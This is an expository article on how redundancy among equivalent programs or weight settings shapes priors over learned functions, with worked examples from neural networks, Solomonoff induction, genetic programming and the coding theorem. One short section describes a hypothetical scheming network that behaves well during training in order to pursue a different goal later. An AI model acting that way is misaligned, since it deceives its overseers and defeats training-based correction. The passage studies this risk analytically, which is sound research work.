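# How the number of equivalent implementations shapes priors over learned programs

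## Programs, functions and the prior that counting implementations creates

In the study of learned programs, redundancy means that many implementations produce the same behaviour. Many different program texts can produce the same outputs, and so can many different settings of a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some behaviours have far more implementations than others. If a learning process is assumed to pick an implementation more or less at random, the behaviours with more implementations are more likely to result. This reasoning appears in the theory of inductive inference, in explanations of why large networks predict well on data they were not trained on, and in AI safety, where researchers disagree about which goals training is likely to produce.

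Engineers also use "redundancy" for spare copies inside one machine. This internal redundancy is a separate matter, because a program with a backup of every routine is still a single implementation.

### Functions and implementations

A function, in the mathematical sense, is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. Sorting a list of numbers into ascending order is one function. Quicksort and bubble sort are two implementations of it, because they rearrange the numbers in different ways but return the same list.

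Equivalent implementations are easier to find in neural networks. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, give the example of hidden units, the elements between a network's input and its output. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the function. A layer of ten distinct units has 3,628,800 such orderings.

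Two implementations are functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every possible input. They are equivalent in training if they give the same output on the training inputs, which is a much weaker condition. For example, the formulas x and x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) agree on the inputs 0, 1 and 2, but on the input 3 the first gives 3 and the second gives 9. Nobody can run a large network on every possible input, so experimenters use a coarser criterion. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) looked only at networks that had fitted their training set perfectly, and distinguished functions by their labels on a separate test set.

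### The induced prior

The parameter-function map is the rule that takes each setting of the weights to the function the network then computes. The term comes from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). Write θ for a setting of the weights and M for the map, so that M(θ) = f means "θ implements f". Now choose some probability distribution over settings. Each function inherits a probability from its implementations:

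P(f) = the sum of P(θ) over all θ with M(θ) = f.

The induced prior assigns each function the sum of the probabilities of the weight settings that implement it. It is a prior in the Bayesian sense because these probabilities hold before any data arrive. When the weights vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.

A toy machine shows the arithmetic. It reads one of eight equally likely three-bit descriptions and can compute only three functions.

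| Function | Descriptions | Number | Induced prior | Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Output on input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 000, 001, 010, 011, 100 | 5 | 5/8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 101, 110 | 2 | 2/8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 111 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prior over descriptions is uniform and the prior over functions is lopsided, with A five times as probable as C.

If we add a fourth bit that the machine ignores, there are sixteen descriptions, and the counts rise to 10, 4 and 2. The induced prior is 10/16, 4/16 and 2/16, the same as before, because each description is half as likely but each function has twice as many. Redundancy leaves relative probabilities unchanged whenever it multiplies every function's count by the same factor.

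Suppose instead that the machine ignores the fourth bit except after 111, where 1110 gives C and 1111 gives A. The counts are then 11, 4 and 1, and the odds of A against C rise from 5:1 to 11:1, because the new bit adds more redundancy to some functions than to others. The prior depends on how the duplicates are distributed across the functions, so their total number alone doesn't determine it.

The same holds when there are infinitely many duplicates. Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, begin with a network of two weights, f(x) = uvx. The settings u = 2, v = 3 and u = 12, v = 0.5 both compute 6x, as does every other point on the infinitely long curve uv = 6. They compare such curves by penalizing large weights, adding up the remaining probability along each curve, and letting the penalty shrink towards zero. The totals all grow without limit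 but at the same rate, so each nonzero product uv has the same share once that growth is divided out. These functions are therefore equally redundant, but only in the limit. By their formula, a penalty of one hundredth (measured against the noise in their model of training) still gives the product 1 about 1.17 times the share of the product 2, and a penalty of one millionth gives it about 1.05 times.

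The cancellation fails when u and v are replaced by square matrices. Portilheiro and colleagues find that a preference remains for functions that ignore, or nearly ignore, some directions of the input. In networks built from ReLU units, which output zero whenever their summed input is negative, this preference favours units that stay switched off. Their calculation shows that simple-looking multiplication can produce either equal or unequal redundancy. It describes the long-run behaviour of an idealised noisy training process, so it does not establish that ordinary training has the same preferences.

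When parameters can be any real number, their values can't all be equally likely, because no uniform distribution exists over all real numbers, as Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) note in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. Researchers substitute a bell curve or a uniform distribution over a bounded box, and "having more implementations" then means having more probability under that substitute. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasonable changes to this distribution barely affected the induced prior, at least for ReLU networks. The choice of architecture or programming language is harder to dismiss, because an induced prior is always relative to that choice. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that choosing parameters means choosing an encoding, and that no encoding is privileged over the others.

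### Guess and check

Data change the probabilities by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior of each function by the probability it gave to what was observed, and then rescales so that everything sums to one. Under exact fit that multiplier is 1 if the function reproduces every training example and 0 if it misses any. There is a very plain procedure that carries this out, known as guess and check. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) sets it down in four steps, in a version that tolerates a small error:

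1. Fix a small tolerance for error on the training data.
2. Draw a setting of the weights at random, without looking at the data.
3. Measure its error on the training data.
4. Keep it if the error is within the tolerance; otherwise go back to step 2.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, describe the result as equivalent to a single draw from the posterior, the distribution that remains after conditioning on the fit. The toy machine lets one check this by hand. Let the training data say that input 1 gives 0 and input 2 gives 1. A and C fit; B does not. Guess and check returns A if the first draw is A, or if the first draw is B and the second is A, and so on:

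5/8 + (2/8)(5/8) + (2/8)²(5/8) + … = (5/8) / (1 − 2/8) = 5/6.

It returns C with probability 1/6. Bayes' rule gives the same two probabilities, since it eliminates B and rescales 5/8 and 1/8 to sum to one. On input 3, which was not in the training data, the machine will therefore answer 1 with probability 5/6.

Before the data, the odds of A against C were 5 to 1. Afterwards they are still 5 to 1, and this is no accident of the numbers. For any two functions f and g that both fit the data S,

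P(f | S) / P(g | S) = P(f) / P(g),

because both priors are multiplied by 1 and divided by the same total. Mingard and colleagues state the consequence for networks: with the training set held fixed, all the variation in posterior probability among the functions that fit comes from the prior of the untrained network. A thousand further examples on which A and C agree would leave the 5 to 1 untouched. One example at input 3 would eliminate A or C outright. No amount of exact data can do anything in between, such as wearing the advantage of the more redundant function down from 5 to 1 to 2 to 1. (Noisy data can, if the two functions give different probabilities to what was observed, but then they no longer fit equally well.)

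Guess and check is far too slow to train anything useful. The average number of draws needed is one divided by the probability that a random draw fits the training data. If all labellings of 32 images into two classes were equally likely, this would be about 4.3 billion draws. Real networks heavily favour some labellings, which can greatly reduce the number. Even so, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that an earlier set of guess-and-check experiments stopped at 32 training examples, and that the computation required rules out much larger ones.

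Practical training uses gradient descent. It starts from random weights and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. It then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope and η sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a small batch of examples at each step.

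Gradient descent does not draw from the posterior. It follows a path from its starting point, so it could in principle usually miss a function that has many implementations. Alexander and colleagues proved that in one simplified family of networks, widening the network reduces guess and check to chance on unseen data, while earlier proofs show that gradient descent does well. In small image classifiers whose weights take only two values, Pakman and colleagues found that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew. The equality of odds is a theorem about guess and check, and it applies to a trained network only as far as gradient descent behaves like guess and check, which has to be tested empirically.

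### Three ways of turning redundancy into a prediction

The oldest approach is a prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting sequences. It gives each output the probability that a universal machine, one that can imitate every other machine when given a suitable program, will produce it when fed random bits. A particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so outputs with short programs are more likely. The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine. A million zeros have low complexity because a line of code can print them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. Some versions of the prior use only the shortest program, and others add up the probabilities of all the programs that produce the output. The coding theorem connects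 these two quantities for finite strings. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* adds up all the descriptions of a hypothesis, and observes that exponentially many longer descriptions may also add to its weight.

For any two fixed universal machines, the complexities they assign to a sequence differ by at most a constant. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that for a given sequence, a suitable choice of machines can make the difference as large as one likes. He also doubts that the preference for simplicity explains why Solomonoff's method predicts well. On his account, the prior guarantees good prediction in the long run because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very broad class.

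Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, deals with continuous weights. Its learning coefficient measures how much volume of weights lies close to a solution, and is lower where near-optimal weights are more plentiful. According to *Patterning* (2026), the posterior favours the lower coefficient among solutions with equal loss. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the theory's account precise for Bayesian prediction, but lists as a central open question whether the same geometry predicts where training by gradient descent ends up.

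Parameter counting is the quickest of the three and the easiest to get wrong. In its crude form, it measures a model's complexity by its total number of weights. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, reject this, arguing that what matters is the distribution over functions that the weights induce. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* takes a good counterexample from the older literature. The curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, α, yet there are arbitrarily large sets of points on which they can produce any pattern of positive and negative signs, given the right α.

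It is better to count the weights that a function requires to be fixed. If each weight can take four values, and one function needs three particular weights fixed where another needs five, the first has 4² = 16 times as many such settings. Buzaglo and colleagues use these counts to prove that a random network that fits its data will usually generalise, provided some much narrower network could have produced the labels. Their proof needs only a lower bound on the number of implementations, but comparing two functions requires more, because the count may miss implementations of either function that have a quite different design.

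### Alike in training, different in goals

Suppose two networks are trained to steer a character through mazes, and in every training maze the exit is a green door in the right-hand wall. One network might learn to steer for green doors and the other for the right-hand wall. They make the same moves in every training maze, but if the green door is in the left-hand wall, they head in opposite directions. They are therefore equivalent in training but not functionally equivalent. Their goals also differ, if "goal" means what a system steers towards across situations, including new ones.

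This gap is common. Wilson and Izmailov describe modern networks as highly underspecified by their data, with different weight settings giving diverse and equally compelling hypotheses. Under guess and check, the odds between the green-door network and the right-hand network are the prior odds, so redundancy has its full effect on them. The sum has one more layer than in the toy machine. Many distinct functions, some clumsy and some deft, count as steering for green doors, and the probability of that goal is the total probability of all such functions that fit the data.

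The maze problem is easy to fix by adding a few mazes with the door on the left. It is harder to fix when the difference concerns training itself. A scheming network, which behaves well in training in order to pursue some other goal later, will match a well-meaning network on the training inputs for as long as it succeeds. More examples of the same kind then don't change the prior odds between the two.

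## Unused bits in programs of fixed length

If two functions fit the training data equally well, the data cannot change the odds between them, so the prior odds matter. In a programming language, these odds can be enormous even if every program of a given length is equally likely. The simplest cause is a machine that stops reading before the end of the program.

### Strings with an END marker

Buzaglo and colleagues give a minimal example in an appendix to their proof about random networks. A description is a string of exactly C bits, which might encode a logical formula or a decision tree. The machine reads the string up to the first END marker and ignores the rest. A string with no END, or with nonsense before it, counts as the function that always returns 0. All 2ᶜ strings are equally likely.

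Let C be 100, and compare a function that has a 20-bit description with one that needs 50 bits, counting the marker in both cases. The 20-bit description leaves 80 bits that can take any values, so 2⁸⁰ strings implement the first function. The 50-bit description leaves 50 bits free, so 2⁵⁰ strings implement the second. Dividing each count by 2¹⁰⁰ gives probabilities of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. The first function is therefore 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as likely as the second. In general, a function with a description of t bits has a probability of at least 2⁻ᵗ, and possibly more, because other descriptions may give the same function.

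The value of C does not affect these figures. Raising it to 1,000 gives each function another 900 ignored bits and multiplies both counts by 2⁹⁰⁰, which cancels in their ratio. The preference comes from the 30 bits that the longer description has to fix and the shorter one leaves free.

This affects how many training examples guess and check needs. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that if a random draw has probability p of matching the true function, (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε training examples are enough to bring the error rate below ε with probability 1 − δ. For an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence, that comes to 250 examples for the 20-bit function and 458 for the 50-bit one, whatever the value of C. The standard guarantee for a rule that might return any fitting string requires 724 examples when C is 100 and 6,962 when C is 1,000.

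The preference for the 20-bit function disappears if the learner picks the single most probable string that fits the data instead of drawing one at random. Every string has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so all the fitting strings tie. The preference appears only when one adds up the probabilities of all the strings that implement each function.

The preference for functions with short descriptions also disappears if the language doesn't allow ignored bits. Suppose the valid strings are those that stop at END, with any length up to 100, and all are equally likely. The 20-bit function and the 50-bit function then have one string each. A random draw will nearly always produce a long description, because long ones far outnumber short ones. One can restore the preference explicitly by giving each valid string of length t the weight 2⁻ᵗ, known as the Kraft prior. The table assumes that each function has only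 one valid description.

| How the learner weighs candidates | 20-bit function | 50-bit function | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 100-bit strings, added up for each function | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2³⁰ to 1 |
| Uniform over 100-bit strings, each string on its own | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 to 1 |
| Uniform over valid strings with no tail | equal | equal | 1 to 1 |
| Kraft prior over valid strings with no tail | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2³⁰ to 1 |

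The top and bottom rows agree exactly, so in this language a uniform prior over padded strings is the same prior as an explicit preference for short descriptions.

### The same argument on a universal machine

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025), whose title refers to singular learning theory and algorithmic information theory, extends the reasoning to a universal machine. Solomonoff's prior usually gives programs weights that fall exponentially with their length. Bushnaq instead gives every program of exactly T bits the same probability, 2⁻ᵀ, and runs them on a "plain" machine, on which a valid program can be the beginning of a longer one.

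The learner predicts a label, 0 or 1, for each of a series of inputs. The labels are generated by a program μ, which may use randomness. Every candidate program gives a probability that the next label is 1, and the learner averages these probabilities, giving more weight to programs that have predicted well so far. The error on a label is −log₂ of the probability the learner gave to the correct label, so a probability of 1/2 gives an error of one bit and a probability of 1/8 gives an error of three bits.

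Let K be the length of the shortest program equivalent to μ, and let T be at least K. Bushnaq's first claim is that the learner's total expected error exceeds the error of μ itself by at most K bits, however many labels there are. The proof has three steps:

1. Any T − K bits can follow the shortest program without affecting what it does. At least 2ᵀ⁻ᴷ of the 2ᵀ programs therefore predict exactly as μ does, and together they have a prior probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ.
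2. The learner's probability for the whole series of labels is an average over all programs, so it is at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that μ gives.
3. Taking −log₂ turns the factor 2⁻ᴷ into an addition of K bits.

If a deterministic 20-bit program produces the labels, the learner loses at most 20 bits in total, while guessing by coin flip would lose 1,000 bits on 1,000 labels. The 20-bit limit is Solomonoff's error bound, and it holds here even though the prior includes no explicit preference for short programs.

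The bound makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, so it would cover a classifier trained on pictures of animals outdoors and then used on pictures taken indoors. But it limits only the total error, so a single prediction can still be very confident and wrong. Suppose the true function needs 50 bits, and a 20-bit rival agrees with it on every input so far. Ignoring all other candidates, the learner gives the rival 2³⁰ times as much weight as the true function. On the first input where the two disagree, the learner gives the correct label a probability of about 2⁻³⁰ and loses about 30 bits, which is within the 50-bit bound. The bound therefore offers little protection on the first input where two functions that are equivalent in training disagree.

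Some programs run forever, so nobody can compute these predictions in full. Bushnaq's second claim concerns a machine with a limited work tape that always stops after a fixed number of steps. The true program may need more time or memory than this machine has, but the learner's total error is still at most the error of any program that runs within the limits, plus that program's length. For example, if a 40-bit program predicts 1,000 labels with an average error of 0.1 bits per label, the learner's total error is at most 140 bits. A given problem may have no short, accurate program within these limits. Bushnaq observes that people do predict many things with practical amounts of computation, and admits to not knowing why.

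The third claim is that changing the machine increases the total error by a limited amount. One machine can run another's programs through a simulator, which adds the simulator's length to every program. The simulator needs memory proportional to the original's and, for a program of t steps, time proportional to t log t. Bushnaq expects the extra length to be small for machines that people ordinarily use. Even so, a limited increase in total error can mean a large change in relative probability. With a 200-bit simulator, for example, changing the machine could reverse a 30-bit advantage.

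In a comment on *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq's earlier sketch of the argument, the mathematician Daniel Murfet objected that bounds of this kind hold for any prior that gives the truth some weight, and that program length matters only if someone builds it into the prior. Bushnaq replied that a uniform prior already accounts for length, because the bits a program does not need are free to vary. Murfet accepted this reasoning, but noted that unused bits give only an upper limit on the learning coefficient, which other kinds of redundancy could lower further. The END example supports both of them. A uniform prior does produce a preference for short descriptions, but only in an encoding that has room for a tail, and someone has to choose that encoding. Bushnaq also derives a similar bound for neural networks, in which a volume of weights replaces the number of programs.

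### Unreachable code

Bits after END can take any value without changing what the program does. Dead code in the middle of a program leaves fewer bits free to vary, because the machine needs an instruction to skip it, and that instruction's bits are fixed.

Suppose the language has a 10-bit skip instruction, in which six bits identify the instruction and four state how many bits to skip, from 0 to 15. Inserting it at one place in the 20-bit program raises the number of fixed bits to 30. The other 70 are free, whether they lie in the skipped block or in the tail. Each choice of block length therefore adds 2⁷⁰ strings to the original 2⁸⁰, an increase of 1/1,024, and all sixteen choices together add 1/64. (These counts leave aside blocks that happen to contain END.)

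A longer program has more places to put a skip. If the 20-bit program has four such places and the 50-bit program has ten, one skip adds about 6% to the first program's count and 16% to the second's. Unreachable code then reduces the shorter program's advantage by about 8%, which hardly matters when that advantage is a factor of a billion. The effect would be larger in a language where a skip took far fewer bits.

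Some ways of describing a function, such as Boolean circuits, have no tail of unused bits. A Boolean circuit is a set of logic gates joined by wires, and an extra gate leaves the function unchanged only if its output doesn't affect the circuit's final output. In the forum post *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff*, the author doubts that the argument from fixed-length programs carries over to a uniform prior on circuits. The argument might hold only up to a certain circuit size, or it might depend on which kinds of circuit are allowed.

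### Random programs that run to the end

Much redundancy can remain even in a small language with no END marker. *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf, 2022) uses a language in which every program has exactly six instructions and computes one output bit from three input bits. Each instruction applies AND, OR, NAND or NOR to two of five registers (the machine's storage cells) and puts the result in one of the two registers that programs can change. This gives 200 possible instructions and 6.4 × 10¹³ programs, but only 256 functions.

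Hu and colleagues drew a billion programs at random. The function that always returns FALSE appeared almost 109 million times, another function appeared 772 times, and 17 functions did not appear at all. Functions that needed more working instructions generally had fewer programs. But two functions whose shortest known programs both had four working instructions appeared 3,130 and 772 times, so the length of the shortest program does not by itself determine how many programs compute a function.

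Much of the unused code in this language comes at the front. The instruction "R0 = R1 AND R1" copies the first input into the output register and overwrites whatever was there. If it comes last, the five earlier instructions can be anything, because programs cannot change the inputs. There are 200⁵, or 320 billion, programs that end with this instruction, and none of them needs extra code to disable the first five.

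The prior over functions can change with program length. In a tutorial on genetic programming, the computer scientist William Langdon proves that the distribution of functions converges to a limit as random programs get longer, and gives the example of a machine with a single bit of memory. Its four instructions set the bit to 0, set it to 1, flip it or leave it alone. With one instruction, each of the four possible functions has a probability of 1/4. With ten, the chance that a program contains neither set instruction is 1/1,024, and if it contains either one, the output doesn't depend on the input. In the limit, the two constant functions each have a probability of 1/2, while flipping the bit and leaving it unchanged have a probability of 0.

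Extra length changes the prior here, unlike in the END language, because every additional instruction runs and may erase something. Langdon shows more generally that most linear programs of this kind compute constants and that the rest are mostly parsimonious. His tutorial describes two ways to prevent the collapse into constants. One is to write-protect the inputs, as Hu and colleagues do, so that they remain available throughout. The other is to use a reversible machine, which never erases anything. On a large reversible machine, every reversible function becomes equally likely as programs lengthen, so the functions have equal redundancy and there is no preference for simple ones.

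The program length needed to get near the limit depends on the machine. Langdon finds that a machine that only counts up and down in a cycle can need programs exponentially long in the size of its memory, while a machine built from AND, NAND, OR and NOR can get close with much shorter programs. The proofs cover linear programs. For programs with iteration and side effects, Langdon (1999) had only limited experiments, which suggested a similar result.

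### Bloat in evolved programs

Genetic programming searches for programs by a process modelled on evolution. It starts with a population of random programs, scores each one on a task, and makes the next generation from the better ones by mutation (random changes) and crossover (swapping pieces between two programs). The programs tend to keep growing after their scores stop improving, which practitioners call bloat, and much of the added code is inert.

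Bloat can make programs very large. Langdon's tutorial reports ten runs in which the task was to reproduce the polynomial x⁴ − x². Nine bloated, and three hit the limit of a million elements within 600 generations. In *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) evolved programs with almost 400 million instructions.

Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, explain the growth by counting equivalent programs. Once improvements become rare, most of the successful new programs only match the score of existing ones. Any given solution has many more long versions than short ones, so a search that moves among equally good programs will mostly find longer ones. They compared runs with and without selection by score, on the task of steering an artificial ant along a trail of food, and found that selection caused the growth.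 This fits their account, since without selection nothing confines the search to programs that solve the task equally well.

The shapes of programs allow a more detailed test. Many systems represent a program as a tree, and the typical depth of a random binary tree grows with the square root of its size. In Langdon's runs, crossover added depth at a roughly steady rate. If the trees keep the most common shapes, their size should therefore approach the square of the number of generations. Growth on the polynomial task rose towards this rate, with an average exponent of 1.9 over generations 12 to 400. On a Boolean logic task, the exponent reached only 1.5. Langdon attributes the shortfall to whole generations in which every program had the same score, so selection could not favour any of them.

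The main rival explanation is that inert code protects the working code. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) reports that several studies found mutation and crossover more likely to harm a program than to improve it. If a program is padded with inert code, a change is more likely to fall where it does no damage, so the program is more likely to pass on its behaviour intact. On this account, long programs spread mainly because their behaviour is more likely to survive these changes, rather than because there are more of them.

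Whether unused instructions protect a program should depend on how mutations are applied. If each program receives exactly one mutation, a program of ten working instructions is always mutated in working code, but adding 90 inert instructions lowers that chance to 10%. If each instruction instead mutates independently with a probability of 1%, the chance that at least one of the ten working instructions mutates is 9.6%, with or without the inert ones. *The Struggle for Existence* (2023) reports this comparison for simulated agents whose programs carried instructions that never ran. The extra instructions improved fitness when each program could mutate only once, but gave no advantage when mutation applied to each instruction separately.

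This shows that protection can operate, but not how much of the bloat in other systems comes from it. In *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, Langdon, Soule and colleagues attribute bloat under common methods of crossover and mutation primarily to the exponential growth in the number of programs with size. They also designed methods that produced considerably less bloat. The outcome therefore depends on both the number of equivalent programs and the rule for moving from one program to the next. Guess and check has no such rule because it draws each program independently.

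The induced prior concerns which behaviour a search finds, while bloat concerns how that behaviour is implemented. Hu and colleagues come closer to studying the prior with walks that change one instruction element at a time and accept a change only if the score does not worsen. Functions with few programs were harder to reach, and walks often passed through functions with many programs on the way to others. But the walks were far more efficient than random drawing. The function that appeared 3,130 times in a billion would take about 320,000 random draws to find on average, yet two of three short walks reached it within 50 steps. Because the score covered all eight possible inputs, only one function could fit perfectly. Redundancy could therefore affect how quickly a walk reached that function, but not which function was correct.

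## Counting all programs against taking the shortest one

A short program followed by free bits has many implementations, but a function might also have many implementations that are all long. Judged by its shortest program, such a function is complex. Judged by the total probability of its programs, it may be simple. Nate Soares, in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, argues that the total is the better measure. He defines the complexity of a function f as

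C(f) = −log₂ of the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all programs that compute f,

where l is the length of each program in bits. If only one program computes f, C(f) is the length of that program, which is also the Kolmogorov complexity of f. Two 17-bit programs have a combined weight of 2 × 2⁻¹⁷ = 2⁻¹⁶, so C(f) is 16 bits although the shortest program has 17. With 256 programs of equal length, C(f) is 8 bits below that length. The sum is the induced prior of f when coin tosses determine the program, and C(f) is the surprise, in bits, of someone who held that prior and then learned that f was the true function. Information theorists call this a cross-entropy, hence the title.

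The two measures can favour different predictions. In Soares's example, one 4-bit program that predicts 0 and three 5-bit programs that predict 1 fit the data. The shortest program predicts 0, but the total weights are 2/32 for 0 and 3/32 for 1, so Solomonoff's method gives 1 a probability of 60%.

The sum depends on what counts as a separate program. If a 20-bit program followed by any extra bits counted as a new program, its versions at each length (20, 21, 22 and so on) would together contribute 2⁻²⁰, and the sum would be infinite. The usual remedy is a prefix-free machine, on which no valid program is the beginning of another. The 20-bit program then counts once, and its weight of 2⁻²⁰ is the chance that a stream of random bits begins with it. The weights of all programs then add to at most 1.

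### Arbitrary conventions and gauge symmetry

Soares considers a program that draws a three-dimensional scene. The programmer has to decide which point is the origin and which way the axes run. These decisions make the program longer without affecting the picture, and every alternative gives a program of about the same length. If the decisions take 30 bits, there are 2³⁰ such programs, each with 2⁻³⁰ of the weight that a program without those bits would have. The two factors cancel, so under Soares's measure the need to choose a convention doesn't reduce the total weight of the programs that draw the scene.

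Physics has a more extreme case. The electric field E and the magnetic field B together have six components at each point in space, but physicists can calculate them from four numbers, a scalar potential φ and the three components of a vector potential A:

E = −∇φ − ∂A/∂t and B = ∇ × A.

Many different potentials give the same fields. For any smooth function Λ of space and time, replacing φ with φ − ∂Λ/∂t and A with A + ∇Λ leaves E and B unchanged. This freedom is a gauge symmetry, and each choice of potentials is a gauge. In quantum mechanics, the same replacement also shifts the phase of a charged particle's wavefunction by an amount that varies from place to place, and no measurement can detect the change.

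An arbitrary Λ has a value at every point in spacetime, so writing one into a program could take an enormous number of bits. Soares, who calls his grasp of gauge theory tenuous, concludes that the laws of physics look much simpler if one adds up the programs for all gauges than if one picks a single program. He takes this as empirical evidence for his measure.

But a single program doesn't have to contain an arbitrary Λ, because a short rule can select one gauge. Requiring that ∇·A = 0 and that the potentials vanish far away leaves only one choice of φ and A for given fields. Soares considers a similar reply about the origin of coordinates, that a program could give the positions of particles relative to each other. He answers that someone still has to choose the order in which to list the particles. But a short rule may fix that order too, and the existence of many long programs doesn't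 rule out a short one. For finite strings, a theorem shows that whenever there are many long programs there is also a short one, up to a constant.

### The coding theorem

Let P(x) be the algorithmic probability of a finite string x on a universal prefix-free machine, and K(x) its Kolmogorov complexity on the same machine. The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974, gives a constant c, the same for every x, such that

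−log₂ P(x) ≤ K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + c.

The quantity −log₂ P(x) is Soares's measure, applied to strings. It cannot exceed K(x), because the shortest program is one of the terms in the sum. The upper bound on K(x) takes more work. The proof that Leon Lang gives in *The Coding Theorem: A Link between Complexity and Probability* constructs a short program for every string with a high total:

1. Run all programs in parallel, a step at a time, starting new ones along the way. Programs that never stop then cannot hold up the others.
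2. Keep a tally for each output string. Whenever a program of l bits stops and prints x, add 2⁻ˡ to the tally of x. The tally rises towards P(x), though nobody can tell in general how close it has come.
3. When the tally of x first reaches 2⁻ᵐ for some whole number m, give x a new codeword of m + 1 bits. If it passes several such thresholds at once, use only the highest.
4. Choose the codewords so that none is the beginning of another. There is enough room for this. The codewords of x all have different lengths, so their weights add up to at most P(x), and the P(x) of all strings add up to at most 1. Lang gives a method that assigns each codeword without knowing which lengths will come later.
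5. To decode a codeword, run the whole procedure again until it assigns that codeword, and print the string that receives it.

The decoder is a fixed program of d bits, and the shortest codeword of x has at most −log₂ P(x) + 2 bits. Together they form a program for x of at most −log₂ P(x) + 2 + d bits, so the constant c is d + 2.

Suppose exactly 2³⁰ programs print x, each 130 bits long. Their total weight is 2³⁰ × 2⁻¹³⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰. As these programs halt one after another, x receives shorter and shorter codewords.

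| Programs that have stopped | Tally of x | New codeword |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2⁻¹³⁰ | 131 bits |
| 2 | 2⁻¹²⁹ | 130 bits |
| 1,024 | 2⁻¹²⁰ | 121 bits |
| 1,048,576 | 2⁻¹¹⁰ | 111 bits |
| 1,073,741,824 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 101 bits |

With a 20-bit decoder, x would have a program of 121 bits. This contradicts the assumption that no other program prints x, so the situation could not arise on a machine with such a short decoder. With a 50-bit decoder, the new program has 151 bits and is longer than the existing ones. In general, if x has 2ᵏ programs of n + k bits, it also has a program of n + 1 + d bits, where d is the length of the decoder in bits. This program is shorter than the others only if k is greater than d + 1.

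The theorem also limits how many shortest programs a string can have. If x had 2ʲ programs of length K(x), P(x) would be at least 2ʲ⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾. The upper bound would then give K(x) ≤ K(x) − j + c, so j can be at most c.

### What a constant leaves open

Several readers of Soares's post replied that specialists had long known this. Some said the field already uses the total probability where it matters. Two had learned in university courses that the measures differ by at most a constant, and one reader objected that physics could therefore supply only a bounded amount of evidence for Soares's measure. Soares added this theorem to his post. He had conjectured that reliance on the shortest program makes many proofs in the field awkward. He now doubted that it explains as much of the awkwardness as he had thought, but still found it plausible that it obscures various theorems.

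He kept the argument from physics. If c were 10 bits, which he calls a very generous assumption, a cluster of long programs could still have up to 1,024 times the weight of the best short program. The theorem does not determine whether the short program has 99% of the total weight or 0.1%.

Soares is right that this matters for odds. Let c be 10, and suppose string x has K(x) = 100 and a total weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, while string y has K(y) = 105 and a total weight of 2⁻⁹⁵. Both strings satisfy the theorem. Judged by their shortest programs, x is 32 times as likely as y, but judged by total weight, y is 32 times as likely as x. More generally, switching between the two measures can change the odds between two strings by up to a factor of 2ᶜ in either direction.

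In practice, c could be much larger than 10, because the decoder has to simulate a universal machine, keep the tallies and assign the codewords. One reader suggested that a sensible programming language might allow a factor well above 10¹⁰⁰. A factor of 10¹⁰⁰ corresponds to a decoder of about 330 bits, or about 42 characters of text. Those 330 bits are negligible beside the complexity of a string that needs a billion bits, but they still allow a very large difference in probability.

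The evidence from physics is weaker. Soares suggests, only as an illustration, that the cluster might outweigh the best short program by a factor of 512. No algorithm can compute K(x), and the length of any known program for x is only an upper limit on it. The program that the theorem supplies is also not one a physicist would write. Readers in the discussion worked out that it would, roughly, run the laws of physics in every gauge, group the runs that produce the same observations, and use a short codeword to pick out one group. Soares accepted that something like this would probably work, but saw no reason to single out that program when so many others produce the same observations.

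### Functions and hypotheses

The theorem concerns strings, whereas Soares defined his measure for functions such as sorting. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang argues that the readers who said the difference was constant were probably wrong about functions. The proof requires identifying which tally to increase when a program stops. This is easy if the program has printed a string. But counting a program toward the sorting function requires knowing that it sorts every possible list correctly, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide this for all programs. Lang knows of no other way to prove the result and thinks it probably fails for functions.

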